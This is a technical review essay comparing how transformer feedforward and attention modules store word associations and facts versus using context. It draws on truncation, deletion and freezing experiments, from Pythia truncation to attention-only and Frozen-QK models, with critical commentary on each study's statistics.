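Chen and colleagues trained a two-block transformer with $\alpha = 0.5$, and it learned to predict the noise token about half the time, which is correct for its training data. When they removed the second feedforward module, the probability of the correct token rose to about 0.98. The intact model gave the two tokens nearly equal logits, so the removed module must have shifted the logit difference towards the noise token by at least about $\ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9$.

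The truncated model is better only when the test has no noise. On sequences like those in training, it would give far too little probability to a token that appears half the time. Not every feedforward module favoured noise, since removing the first one made the model predict the noise token with high probability. When the second module was a plain linear map, removing either module helped, and removing the first helped more. Where the association is stored therefore depends on the design of the network.

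In a harder version of the task, the model also had to choose between two candidates by counting how often each had followed the trigger. Removing the last feedforward module improved accuracy in models with three to seven blocks trained with plain gradient descent. With Adam, a more common training method, truncating that module's input matrix helped in models with three and four blocks, but the five-block model failed to train properly.

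### Why the feedforward module learns the noise first

After about five training steps on the original task, the model predicted noise almost every time. It learned to find the correct token only later. Chen and colleagues explain this order with a simplified model in which one attention head and one linear feedforward matrix each contribute to the logits. The weights of both start at zero.

Let $\Delta$ be the noise token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. Theorem 1 gives this margin for each module after one gradient step on $m$ sequences of length $T$, with $N$ ordinary tokens in the vocabulary. Slightly simplified, it states that with high probability

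$$|\Delta_{\text{FFN}} - \eta_F\,\alpha| \le \eta_F\, O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}}\right)$$

$$\left|\Delta_{\text{Attn}} - \eta_V\frac{\alpha}{N}\right| \le \eta_V\, O\!\left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{TN}+\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\ln N}{m}} + \frac{\ln N}{m}\right)$$

where $\eta_F$ and $\eta_V$ are the learning rates of the feedforward matrix and attention's value matrix, and $O$ hides constant factors. The left side of each line is the distance between the margin and its expected size, and the right side limits the random error.

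The feedforward signal is strong because every sequence ends in the trigger, so every example updates the response to the same input. The update for each token is the share of sequences in which it comes next, minus the probability $1/(N+1)$ that the untrained model assigns it. With 65 ordinary tokens and 50 percent noise, this is 0.5 − 0.015 = 0.485 for the noise token. For each ordinary token it is about −0.007, because the correct answer varies between sequences.

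Attention initially gives every position the same weight, so it passes on an average of many different token vectors. An average of $N$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a squared length of $1/N$, which makes the expected margin $N$ times smaller. At equal learning rates, the margins in this example would be about 0.008 for attention and 0.5 for the feedforward matrix.

Raising attention's learning rate by a factor of $N$ would make the two signals equal, but it would also multiply the random error. The last error term would become $N \ln N / m$, so attention needs roughly $N$ sequences, up to logarithmic factors, before the theorem guarantees a clear signal. The feedforward matrix needs a number that grows only with $\ln N$.

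These are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that attention would fail with fewer sequences. Each training step in the experiment used 512 sequences, almost eight times the number of ordinary tokens. The smaller expected signal may therefore explain the order of learning better than random error does.

### How attention learns to avoid the noise

Once the feedforward matrix predicts noise with the right probability, the model has little left to learn about the noise token, but it still spreads the remaining probability over all ordinary tokens. Further training teaches the value matrix to copy, so that attending to "m" raises the logit of "m". The query and key matrices then receive a stronger signal to attend to "m" after the trigger than to "#" after it, because only attending to "m" reduces the remaining error.

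Theorem 2 in Chen and colleagues confirms this for the simplified model with unlimited data. After one update, attention scores for positions after the trigger exceed those for other positions by at least order $N^{-3}$. Among the positions after the trigger, the correct token scores higher than the noise token by at least order $N^{-4}$. These margins are tiny, but the fully trained two-block model clearly avoided attending to the noise. A model first trained without noise attended to every token after the trigger, then learned to avoid the noise token when training continued with noise.

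One of the derivations behind this result assumes that the noise token is rarer than the ordinary tokens. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation would give the opposite result if the noise token were more common. This limits what the theory can explain about real text, because "the" is one of the most common words in English.

### Where the association goes without feedforward modules

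If a model has no feedforward modules, attention has to store the noise association as well. Chen and colleagues studied this using a single matrix, trained on noisy data, that maps each input to its correct output. For two inputs, the trained matrix has one component that distinguishes the inputs and another that favours the noise token whatever the input. The following numbers are invented but have the form that their proof derives.

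| Source | Correct token | Other token | Noise token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component with singular value 6.0 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
| Component with singular value 2.5 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 1.44 |
| Total logit | 2.28 | −3.72 | 1.44 |
| Probability with both components | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Probability with the larger one only | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Theorem 3 proves that at noise levels between 20 and 40 percent, the full matrix eventually predicts noise exactly as often as it appears in the training data. If we keep only the larger component, the probability of predicting noise falls towards zero as training continues.

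The separation was much less clean in a two-block transformer without feedforward modules. Keeping 5 percent of the rank of one attention matrix slightly improved the model's predictions, but keeping 1 percent ruined them. With a large vocabulary, the noise component may not have the smallest singular value. Attention can evidently store this association, as Nichani and colleagues' theory would suggest, but truncation can't always remove it cleanly.

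### "The" before "Spain" in Pythia

Chen and colleagues then tested Pythia-1B, a 16-block model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They gave it the prompt "Madrid is located in" and truncated the input matrix of the last feedforward module to 1.25 percent of its rank.

| Next token | Full model | Truncated model |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
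| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Part of the gain for "Spain" is probability that "the" and "a" lost. If the other tokens had gained it in proportion to their original probabilities, "Spain" would have risen to about 0.18. It rose to 0.30, so truncation also increased the probability of "Spain" relative to other specific continuations.

But the full model could already produce the fact without truncation. It continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", and it predicted "Spain" directly when the prompt ended in "the country of". Rewording the prompt had much the same effect as truncation, although it can't show which module stored the fact, because a new prompt changes the input to every module.

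The other test used 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the expected answer is "Mary". Between about 10 and 1,000 training steps, the model consistently predicted "the" and hardly distinguished between the two names. The correct name began to gain probability after about 500 steps, and after 2,000 steps it was more probable than both "the" and the other name. At 14,000 steps, truncation raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. For "Spain" and "the", the ratio rose from 0.16 to 11.3.

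The order of learning matches the synthetic task, but the checkpoints only show when the whole model learned each prediction. Freezing one kind of module during training is a more direct test of which module learns each one. Chen and colleagues also chose the matrix and rank separately for each task, using the eleventh block for the names and the sixteenth for the facts. The setting for facts also lowered the probability of "the" on 20 other factual prompts, so the effect is not limited to the Madrid prompt.

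Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, located simple word associations in Pythia-1B more directly. They searched for a small set of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone, with all other weights in the blocks set to zero. Keeping 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings was enough to match such predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.959. At the end of training, 82.1 percent of the weights in the set they analysed were in feedforward modules and the rest were in attention. Feedforward modules hold about two thirds of the weights in these blocks, so their share of the set is only moderately higher than chance would give.

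The first feedforward module contained more of these weights than any other, whereas LASER usually works best in late modules. The components LASER removes are therefore unlikely to be the model's main store of last-token associations. A late module receives a vector that already contains information from earlier words, so it may favour "the" because of the whole phrase "Madrid is located in". The concentration in the first feedforward module was present before training, so it may partly reflect the architecture and the search method.

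### Truncation and demonstrations on GSM8K

Chen and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using one to eight demonstrations, each with worked reasoning. They truncated the output matrix of one late feedforward module to 2 percent of its rank. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after truncation.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
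| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation raised all three models' scores with one or two demonstrations and lowered them with four or eight. Only Phi-3's gain with one demonstration was large. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.4 points. Many of the other changes could therefore be due to chance. The settings also came from a search, which tends to exaggerate gains if it uses the same questions as the final test.

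Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may promote reasoning from context by removing misleading associations. Another possibility is that truncation and demonstrations both help the model answer in the expected form. With several demonstrations, truncation would then have less to improve, and the damage it does would become visible. In every model, starting from the intact version with one demonstration, adding a second demonstration raised accuracy more than truncation did.

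The table can't separate these explanations, because extra demonstrations may improve both format and reasoning. Going from one demonstration to eight raised the full Phi-3's score by 26.7 points and the truncated version's by only 16.2. Truncation may have made the added demonstrations less necessary or harder to use. Testing a plain instruction about format instead of more demonstrations, and counting unusable answers separately, would help distinguish these possibilities.

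### Is factual recall a form of reasoning?

Chen and colleagues define a distributional association as a prediction that depends only on the last token, and in-context reasoning as one that depends on several tokens. They therefore count predicting "Spain" after "Madrid is located in" as reasoning, because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in", though they concede that it could also count as retrieving an association. Both Meng and colleagues and Jin and colleagues treat such predictions as recall of stored knowledge, since the prompt does not contain the answer.

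The interpretation of the truncation result depends on whether recall counts as reasoning or as stored knowledge. If it counts as reasoning, the result fits a division in which feedforward modules store associations and attention does the reasoning. If it counts as stored knowledge, damaging a feedforward module made that knowledge easier to express, which seems to conflict with the claim that feedforward modules store facts. The claim could still be true, because the fact could be in another feedforward module or in the components that truncation kept. The noisy recall task can't resolve this because it involves no lasting facts. Its correct token changes with every sequence, so it compares last-token associations with copying.

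An experiment on OLMo-2-7B suggests that factual recall behaves more like memorisation than reasoning from the prompt. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited feedforward matrices in three late blocks. They removed weight directions along which small changes hardly affect the average loss, on the theory that only a few texts depend on each of these directions.

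| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent on the names of companies' chief executives but changed little on countries' largest cities. LASER, by contrast, had improved accuracy most on rare facts. Sharma and colleagues looked for the edits that gave the highest accuracy on each task, whereas Merullo and colleagues looked for those that caused the greatest loss of memorised text. Merullo and colleagues also removed small singular values, as LASER does, which reduced exact recitation of training passages from 99.9 to 3.0 percent. Small components can therefore contain useful stored information as well as generic words.

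The study did not edit attention, so it can't show whether similar damage to attention would hurt the same tasks. Its results do show that GSM8K tests more than one ability. On one problem, the edited model reproduced every step of the original model's reasoning but added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. If LASER does similar damage, some of the accuracy lost with eight demonstrations could come from worse arithmetic, even if the model reads the problem and the examples as well as before.

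## Training models with one module missing or frozen

Damaging a trained model can show what it relies on, but not whether it could have learned to work without the missing part, because the rest of the network developed alongside that part. If researchers delete or freeze a module before training, the other weights can adapt. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that this adaptation can make a large difference. Cutting the links between attention and feedforward modules ruined trained models, but a model trained without most of those links lost very little performance.

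However, a model trained with one module missing or frozen may work differently from a standard model. If an attention-only model learns a fact, then attention can store it, but a standard model may still keep the same fact in its feedforward modules.

Deleting modules also makes a model smaller, which could hurt its performance whichever kind of module is removed. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) describes a control for this in small networks that find the object a phrase refers to in an image. Four standard blocks have 4.74 million trainable parameters, and deleting their feedforward modules leaves 2.64 million. The control is a network with eight attention-only blocks and 4.75 million parameters. If four attention-only blocks do worse than the standard network but eight match it, the four-block model probably only lacked parameters. If eight also do worse,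 the feedforward computation itself is probably useful.

### Moving feedforward parameters elsewhere

One early experiment deleted the feedforward modules but kept about as many parameters. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, gave each attention head a list of $N$ learned keys and values, called persistent vectors, in addition to the keys and values it computes from the text. If $s_j$ is the score of position $j$, $v_j$ its value, $r_i$ the score of stored key $i$ and $m_i$ the stored value, the head computes

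$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i} m_i}{\sum_j e^{s_j} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

The stored vectors are the same for every text, like feedforward weights. A plain feedforward module becomes attention over a fixed list of keys and values if a softmax replaces its usual nonlinear function. Huben and Morris's bias token, which lets a head imitate a neuron, uses the same idea with a single extra position.

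On enwik8, a set of Wikipedia text, the 114-million-parameter version had a loss of 0.98 bits per character, the same as a standard transformer with 209 million parameters. On text8, a similar dataset, its loss was 1.08, compared with 1.07 for the standard model. Without the persistent vectors, the model did much worse, but it also had only about 38 million parameters left in its attention matrices. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of removing feedforward computation from the effect of removing parameters.

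Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried assigning half of the heads to the text and the other half to the stored vectors, which worked worse than letting every head use both. However, the split left half of the stored vectors unused, so the result is only weak evidence against separating context from memory.

Researchers can also keep the feedforward computation but reuse its weights. Pires, Lopes and colleagues (2023), in *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need*, trained translation models with six encoder blocks, which read the source sentence, and six decoder blocks, which write the translation. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

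| Model | Parameters (millions) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 228 | 35.6 |
| No feedforward modules | 127 | 33.5 |
| One shared feedforward module in the encoder, none in the decoder | 136 | 35.3 |
| The same, with the shared module 12 times as wide | 228 | 36.5 |
| One shared set of self-attention weights in the decoder | 207 | 26.5 |

Translation therefore did not need separate feedforward weights in every block, and using the same number of parameters for one wide module worked better. In a decoder-only translation model, a wide shared module also scored slightly higher than the standard design (36.1 against 35.8). Sharing the decoder's self-attention weights was far more harmful, although sharing the encoder's lowered the score by only 0.1 points. Translation relies little on stored facts because the source sentence supplies most of the content, so we can infer little about factual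 recall from these results.

### Models without attention

Training a model without attention is less informative if nothing replaces it, because the model then can't combine information from different tokens. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses 113-million-parameter models of this kind only to compare two feedforward designs, and treats the results as limited evidence about language modelling.

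Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, controlled for size by replacing every attention module with a gated feedforward module that had the same number of parameters. Their 500-million-parameter model scored close to chance on most of seven zero-shot tasks, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 993.5. Extra feedforward capacity can't make up for having no way to move information between positions. When they replaced attention in only every second block, average accuracy was 9.2 points higher than when they replaced it in every block.

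Communication between positions doesn't have to depend on the text's content, though. In the same study, models whose attention patterns were identical for every text kept more than 92 percent of the standard model's average accuracy. This figure overstates their performance, because guessing would score 39.3 on this average. If the standard model scored 50, for example, a model with 92 percent of that score would get 46 and keep only about 60 percent of the standard model's advantage over guessing.

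Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, had earlier built a network called gMLP with no attention at all. Each block works like a feedforward module, except that it splits its hidden numbers into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and computes

$$Z_1 \odot (W Z_2 + b)$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix with one weight for every pair of positions, and these weights are the same for every input. The researchers trained gMLP like BERT, to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so the results may not carry over to models that generate text from left to right.

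A large gMLP had a perplexity of 3.32, compared with 3.35 for a transformer of similar size. After further training on specific tasks, it was slightly better than the transformer at judging the sentiment of single sentences but worse at finding answers in a passage, scoring 78.3 against 81.0 on SQuAD 2.0. Adding attention with a single head of width 128 raised that score to 85.4, though the new model had fewer parameters than either of the others. On a task that compares two sentences, these small heads mostly matched words in one sentence to words in the other. This suggests that attention is most useful when a model has to find related content at positions that vary from text to text.

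### Counting the facts a model stores

Neither perplexity nor translation quality directly measures how much knowledge a model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured it by training models on biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The place of work depends on the employer. The other five attributes have 67,200, 200, 300, 100 and 263 possible values, so recording them for one person takes

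$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

A model that stores 2 bits per parameter therefore needs about 23 parameters per person for these attributes.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of nearly every design stored about 2 bits per parameter, including GPT-2 models with no feedforward modules. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the standard GPT-2 models still stored at least 1 bit per parameter, but removing all the feedforward modules lowered the capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Shrinking the feedforward modules instead of removing them made almost no difference in either case.

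Attention can therefore store facts as efficiently as the whole standard model, but it seems to need more repetitions. This fits Chen and colleagues' account, in which feedforward modules learn simple associations first. But it seems to conflict with Dana and colleagues' one-layer experiment, where the attention-only model memorised more.

Allen-Zhu and Li also mention, without giving numbers, that removing the last block from a model near its capacity can destroy far more than that block's share of the facts. Removal experiments would then exaggerate how much each block stores.

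### Matching depth, compute and parameters

*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, by Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, tested how deleting feedforward modules affects ordinary language modelling. Deletion changes a model's parameter count, the computation it does per token and the number of modules the text passes through. No single comparison can hold all three constant, so the researchers compared one attention-only design with three standard ones.

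The attention-only model has 20 blocks and a width of 512. It uses grouped-query attention, which shrinks its attention modules, while the standard models have wide gated feedforward modules, so one feedforward module has as many parameters as four attention modules. Deleting the four feedforward modules from a four-block standard model frees enough parameters for 16 more attention modules, for a total of 20.

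All the models were trained on 105 billion tokens of SYNTH, a synthetic collection of questions with worked reasoning and answers. The table shows how much lower the standard model's prediction loss is than that of the attention-only model, which has 24.1 million parameters and uses about 0.40 billion operations per token in training.

| What the standard model matches | Blocks | Parameters (millions) | Operations per token (billions) | Lead (nats) |
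|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87.1 | 0.72 | 0.470 |
| Compute | 9 | 43 | 0.39 | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24.1 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

A lead of 0.47 nats means the standard model gives the correct token about 1.6 times as much probability on average. But the attention-only model in this comparison has 72 percent fewer parameters. When the two models use equal compute, the standard model still has more parameters, because attention uses many operations to compare positions, and these comparisons require no weights. When the models have equal numbers of parameters, the lead almost disappears, but the attention-only model needs twice as much compute.

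Ndubuaku and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model. Under their main training method, the best rate for the standard model was twice that for the attention-only model, so using the same rate for both would have biased the comparison.

They tried attention-only models with 8, 20, 32 and 48 blocks at the same parameter count and found that 20 worked best. But they report no similar search for the standard model of equal size, which had only four blocks. A narrower and deeper standard model might have had a larger lead.

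### How certain the smallest gap is

The 0.006-nat gap comes from two pairs of runs, with differences of 0.0055 and 0.0054. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and finished 0.049 nats behind. Excluding that run from the main estimate is reasonable, since its loss had stayed within 0.002 nats of another standard run until shortly before the end.

The published averages imply that the attention-only model in the third pair reached a loss of about 2.065, while the other two attention-only models reached about 2.070. The two stable standard models averaged 2.065. If the unstable standard model had matched them, the third pair's gap would have been close to zero. Random differences between runs are therefore about as large as the gap, and the close agreement between the first two pairs makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

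More training reduced the gap. With models trained and tuned separately for each training length, the gap was 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens, 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attention-only models catch up when they are trained on facts more often.

The gap did not grow with model size in the tested range. After training on 31.5 billion tokens, the attention-only model was ahead by 0.045 nats at the smallest size, where its standard partner had only two blocks. The standard models led by about 0.02 nats between 16 and 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings. No model in the study had more than 87 million parameters in total, and only one size of attention-only model was trained for the longest duration. It is unknown whether larger attention-only models would also catch up if trained longer.

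### A much larger gap in another study

In *Attention Is Not All You Need: The Importance of Feedforward Networks in Transformer Models*, Gerber (2025) also matched parameter counts but found a substantial advantage for feedforward modules, measured by loss on book and Wikipedia text.

| Model | Width | Parameters (millions) | Books | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 24 blocks | 1,024 | 323 | 4.259 | 3.001 |
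| Attention-only, 24 blocks | 1,024 | 121 | 4.610 | 3.446 |
| Attention-only, 24 blocks | 1,728 | 322 | 4.495 | 3.333 |
| Attention-only, 72 blocks | 1,024 | 322 | 4.720 | 3.506 |

Widening the attention-only model recovered only about a third of the lost performance on books and a quarter on Wikipedia. Adding blocks made it perform worse than the smaller model, the opposite of what we would expect from Ndubuaku and colleagues.

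Training length is a likely reason the two studies differ. Gerber trained each model for one pass through the data, about 37 million tokens of books or 131 million tokens of Wikipedia. The models in the other study were 13 times smaller and were trained on 105 billion tokens. If attention-only models learn more slowly, their disadvantage should be largest after short training.

Gerber also used one learning rate for every model and ran each experiment only once. Models with fewer feedforward layers had trouble training under the initial settings, so the final settings may still have suited them poorly. Ndubuaku and colleagues, by contrast, saw instability only in standard models when using their main settings. Their attention-only model failed to train when they stopped normalising the queries and keys, so whether a deep attention-only model trains can depend on details of the attention module.

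Because of these differences, the larger gap is weak evidence of what attention-only models can achieve with good training, and better evidence of the effect of simply removing the feedforward modules from a common design and training the model briefly.

### Where the attention-only model falls behind

A small average gap could hide a large loss on a few kinds of token. Ndubuaku and colleagues compared the equal-sized models on the question, reasoning and answer sections of SYNTH documents. The table gives the differences in nats per token, and positive numbers mean the standard model predicted better.

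| Section | Share of tokens | Gap at 31 billion tokens | Gap at 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5.8% | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.008 | −0.004 |
| Answer | 35.9% | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| Whole sample | 100% | 0.011 | −0.0025 |

The disadvantage persists in the questions, which come first, so the model has the least earlier text to use there. The researchers conclude that feedforward modules help mainly when the context contains little information and the model has to rely on its weights.

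Before the measurements, the researchers had incorrectly predicted that the gap would be largest on exercises that test memorised knowledge. After 31 billion tokens, the attention-only model was worse on those exercises but better on mathematics, editing and questions with a source in the prompt. By 105 billion tokens, it was ahead on all four.

So the disadvantage on questions is not clearly a failure to recall facts. Predicting how a question begins depends heavily on common phrases and likely topics, which are closer to what Chen and colleagues call distributional associations than to a fact such as the location of the Colosseum. Both models had also seen nearly all of the sampled documents in training, about one and a half times each. Their exposure was equal, but the standard model may have remembered those particular questions better, which could explain part of the gap.

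### LAMBADA, SciQ and the web-text prediction

Two zero-shot benchmarks seemed to support the division between recall and context. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which Ndubuaku and colleagues treat as a test of recall for models trained on SYNTH. SciQ consists of science questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The scores are percentages. Training runs on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, used 31.5 billion tokens instead of 105 billion.

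| Model | Training text | LAMBADA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, 24 million | SYNTH | 11.1 | 74.2 |
| Standard, 24 million | SYNTH | 13.4 | 66.1 |
| Standard, 43 million | SYNTH | 17.8 | 63.4 |
| Standard, 87 million | SYNTH | 11.1 | 63.0 |
| Attention-only, 24 million | FineWeb-Edu | 20.3 | 70.5 |
| Standard, 24 million | FineWeb-Edu | 18.1 | 70.7 |

Among the equal-sized models trained on SYNTH, the standard one did better on LAMBADA and the attention-only one did better on SciQ. The SciQ difference is convincing for these models because the worst of the three attention-only runs beat the best of the three standard runs. The researchers had also predicted that this difference would grow with training.

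The attention-only model's higher SciQ score is harder to explain. It has five times as many attention modules as the standard model of equal size, which might help it use the passage. But the 87-million-parameter model has just as many attention modules and a much lower loss on SYNTH, and it still scored 11 points lower on SciQ, so a shortage of attention modules can't explain its lower score. Feedforward modules may make a model rely more on what it has memorised, or fit it more closely to SYNTH's format.

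LAMBADA is a poor measure of recall here. The largest standard model did no better on it than the attention-only model, and training on FineWeb-Edu reversed the ranking of the equal-sized models. Ndubuaku and colleagues suggest that LAMBADA tests recall when its text is unlike the training data, and use of context when the two are similar. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the reversal, so testing it would require a new prediction.

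The FineWeb-Edu models provided one such test of the broader account. Web text contains many tokens that the preceding text does little to predict, so before training, the researchers predicted a loss gap between 0.02 and 0.05 nats. The measured gap was 0.040. This is useful support, though the lower end of the predicted range was easy to reach because the gap on SYNTH at nearly the same budget was already 0.019. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

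Two of the study's eight registered predictions failed outright. One was about memorisation answers, and the other was that repeated training data would affect the two kinds of model differently. When the researchers cut the number of different documents from 78 million to 2 million, so that the models saw each one about 18 times, the loss changed by no more than 0.01 nats for either kind. If feedforward modules were much better at memorising repeated text, we might have expected a clearer difference, although average loss does not measure memorisation directly.

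### Which weight matrices keep changing

Ndubuaku and colleagues looked for signs of where the models stored information by following the stable rank of each weight matrix during training:

$$\text{stable rank}(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values used in LASER, ordered from largest to smallest. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.1, because one direction dominates. If both values were 3, the stable rank would be 2.

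The query and key matrices reached a nearly constant stable rank within the first quarter of training. The matrices that write to the residual stream kept gaining stable rank until the learning rate began to fall. This growth was largest in the last matrix of the feedforward module in standard models, and in attention's output projection in attention-only models.

The researchers interpret this as storage moving to attention when the feedforward modules are absent. The pattern fits that explanation, but stable rank measures how evenly a matrix uses its directions, not what they represent. Finding particular facts in the output projection, or removing parts of it and testing recall, would be stronger evidence.

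### Freezing weights at their random starting values

Freezing a module keeps it in place but prevents it from learning, so the architecture and the amount of computation stay almost the same. Freezing is a milder intervention than deletion because a randomly initialized feedforward module still applies a nonlinear function that trained attention can use.

Dong and colleagues compared a standard Llama-style transformer with three modified versions:

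- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random initial values. The value matrices still learn.
- Frozen-MLP keeps all the feedforward matrices at their initial values.
- MixiT replaces the attention weights with a random matrix that is the same for every text. Its value matrices and feedforward modules still learn.

In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 random key-value pairs and then repeats one key. The model has to give that key's value. The k-hop task repeats the operation of an induction head several times. For example, "adcada" ends in "a", and the previous "a" was followed by "d". The "d" before that one was followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

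| Model | Retrieval | k-hop | Loss on Wikipedia | Loss on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.99% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen-MLP | 100% | 99.89% | not reported | not reported |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 96.73% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 48.58% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

Both tasks require the model to find the right position by its content, which it can do without trained feedforward modules. MixiT fails because its mixing pattern can't change with the text.

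Frozen-QK's success is more surprising, and is possible because the attention score depends on the vectors in the residual stream as well as on the matrices. Suppose the frozen matrices happen to make the score equal to the first coordinate of the current position's vector times the second coordinate of the other position's vector. Training can't change this rule, but it can change the embeddings and earlier modules so that the right pairs of positions have large values in those coordinates. Dong and colleagues found that Frozen-QK formed an induction head in this way. They also proved that, on bounded inputs, a block with frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function that uses only earlier positions, but their proof doesn't establish how many heads this takes.

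Attention can still learn in Frozen-QK, because its trained value matrices determine what information to move and other trained weights influence where it comes from. Its language modelling is less competitive than Dong and colleagues suggest. A loss of 3.07 instead of 2.78 on Wikipedia corresponds to a perplexity of about 21.5 instead of 16.1, though the difference on FineWeb-Edu is smaller. Losses for Frozen-MLP are missing, so the results don't show how much feedforward training matters for ordinary text.

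MixiT did well on several other tasks. It added ten-digit numbers with 100 percent accuracy and classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.56 percent accuracy, slightly better than the standard model's 90.55 percent. Both tasks use context, but in the addition task the digits that belong together are always at the same positions, and the sentiment of a review often depends on its words as a whole. The common claim that attention handles context therefore covers two abilities, combining information from different positions and selecting positions by their content, and only the second requires attention weights that depend on the text.

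When a model succeeds with one module frozen, its embeddings may account for part of that success, along with the module that was trained. A two-block transformer with its attention and feedforward modules both frozen still learned the addition task perfectly when only the layers before and after the blocks were trained. With eight blocks, its accuracy fell to 23.53 percent, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the token vectors becoming too similar.

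### Bits per parameter

The memorisation test used $512^2 = 262{,}144$ arbitrary keys, each paired with one of 512 values. Since one value takes 9 bits to record, the whole set contains about 2.36 million bits. Dong and colleagues define capacity as

$$\frac{9 \times 512^2 \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{trainable parameters}}$$

Frozen-QK stored 2.25 bits per parameter and Frozen-MLP stored 1.13, recalculated from the accuracies and parameter counts in the paper's table. The two figures are swapped in the paper's text.

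| Model | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.14 |

Freezing the feedforward modules therefore did by far the most damage. The standard model had learned every pair, so its capacity could be even higher than 2.98 bits per parameter.

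Dividing by the number of trainable parameters doesn't make the comparison fully fair. Freezing the feedforward modules removes 395,520 trainable parameters, while freezing the query and key matrices removes only 66,048. The value and output matrices should have the same total size as the query and key matrices. That leaves about 263,000 parameters outside the attention and feedforward modules, mostly in the embeddings, so about two thirds of Frozen-MLP's trainable parameters are outside attention. If embeddings are a poor place to store arbitrary pairs, Frozen-MLP's low figure per parameter is weaker evidence about attention than it seems.

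Training was also short. Over 10,000 steps, at the batch sizes Dong and colleagues considered, each pair would have appeared roughly 10 to 40 times. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without feedforward modules lagged at 100 appearances but caught up at 1,000. Frozen-MLP might also improve with longer training, though its random feedforward modules could continue to interfere.

Freezing the query and key matrices also reduced the number of memorised pairs, by 31 percent, though it removed only 8 percent of the trainable parameters. A model with under 800,000 parameters can't have a separate embedding for each of 262,144 keys, so each key must consist of several tokens. Attention has to combine these tokens before a feedforward module can identify the pair. This supports Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the two modules work together on memorisation.

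### What the freed parameters can do

In the two main studies, models did not need trained feedforward modules to find information in the prompt. Frozen-MLP solved the retrieval task, and the attention-only models did well when a passage contained the answer. But both did worse than models with trained feedforward modules on some predictions that depend on information stored in the weights.

The two studies found losses of different sizes, partly because only one compensated for the parameters it froze or removed. Dong and colleagues froze half of the standard model's parameters and added none. Ndubuaku and colleagues replaced the feedforward modules with extra attention modules that had the same number of parameters, and almost all of the loss disappeared. Training Frozen-MLP with enough extra attention to match the standard model's number of trainable parameters would show whether this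 also removes almost all of the loss in memorising arbitrary pairs.

Whether a model needs feedforward modules therefore depends on which resource is scarce. An attention-only model might suit a phone, where memory limits the number of parameters. When training compute is scarce, the standard design is clearly better, and its 0.26-nat lead is a fair measure of what feedforward modules add at that scale.

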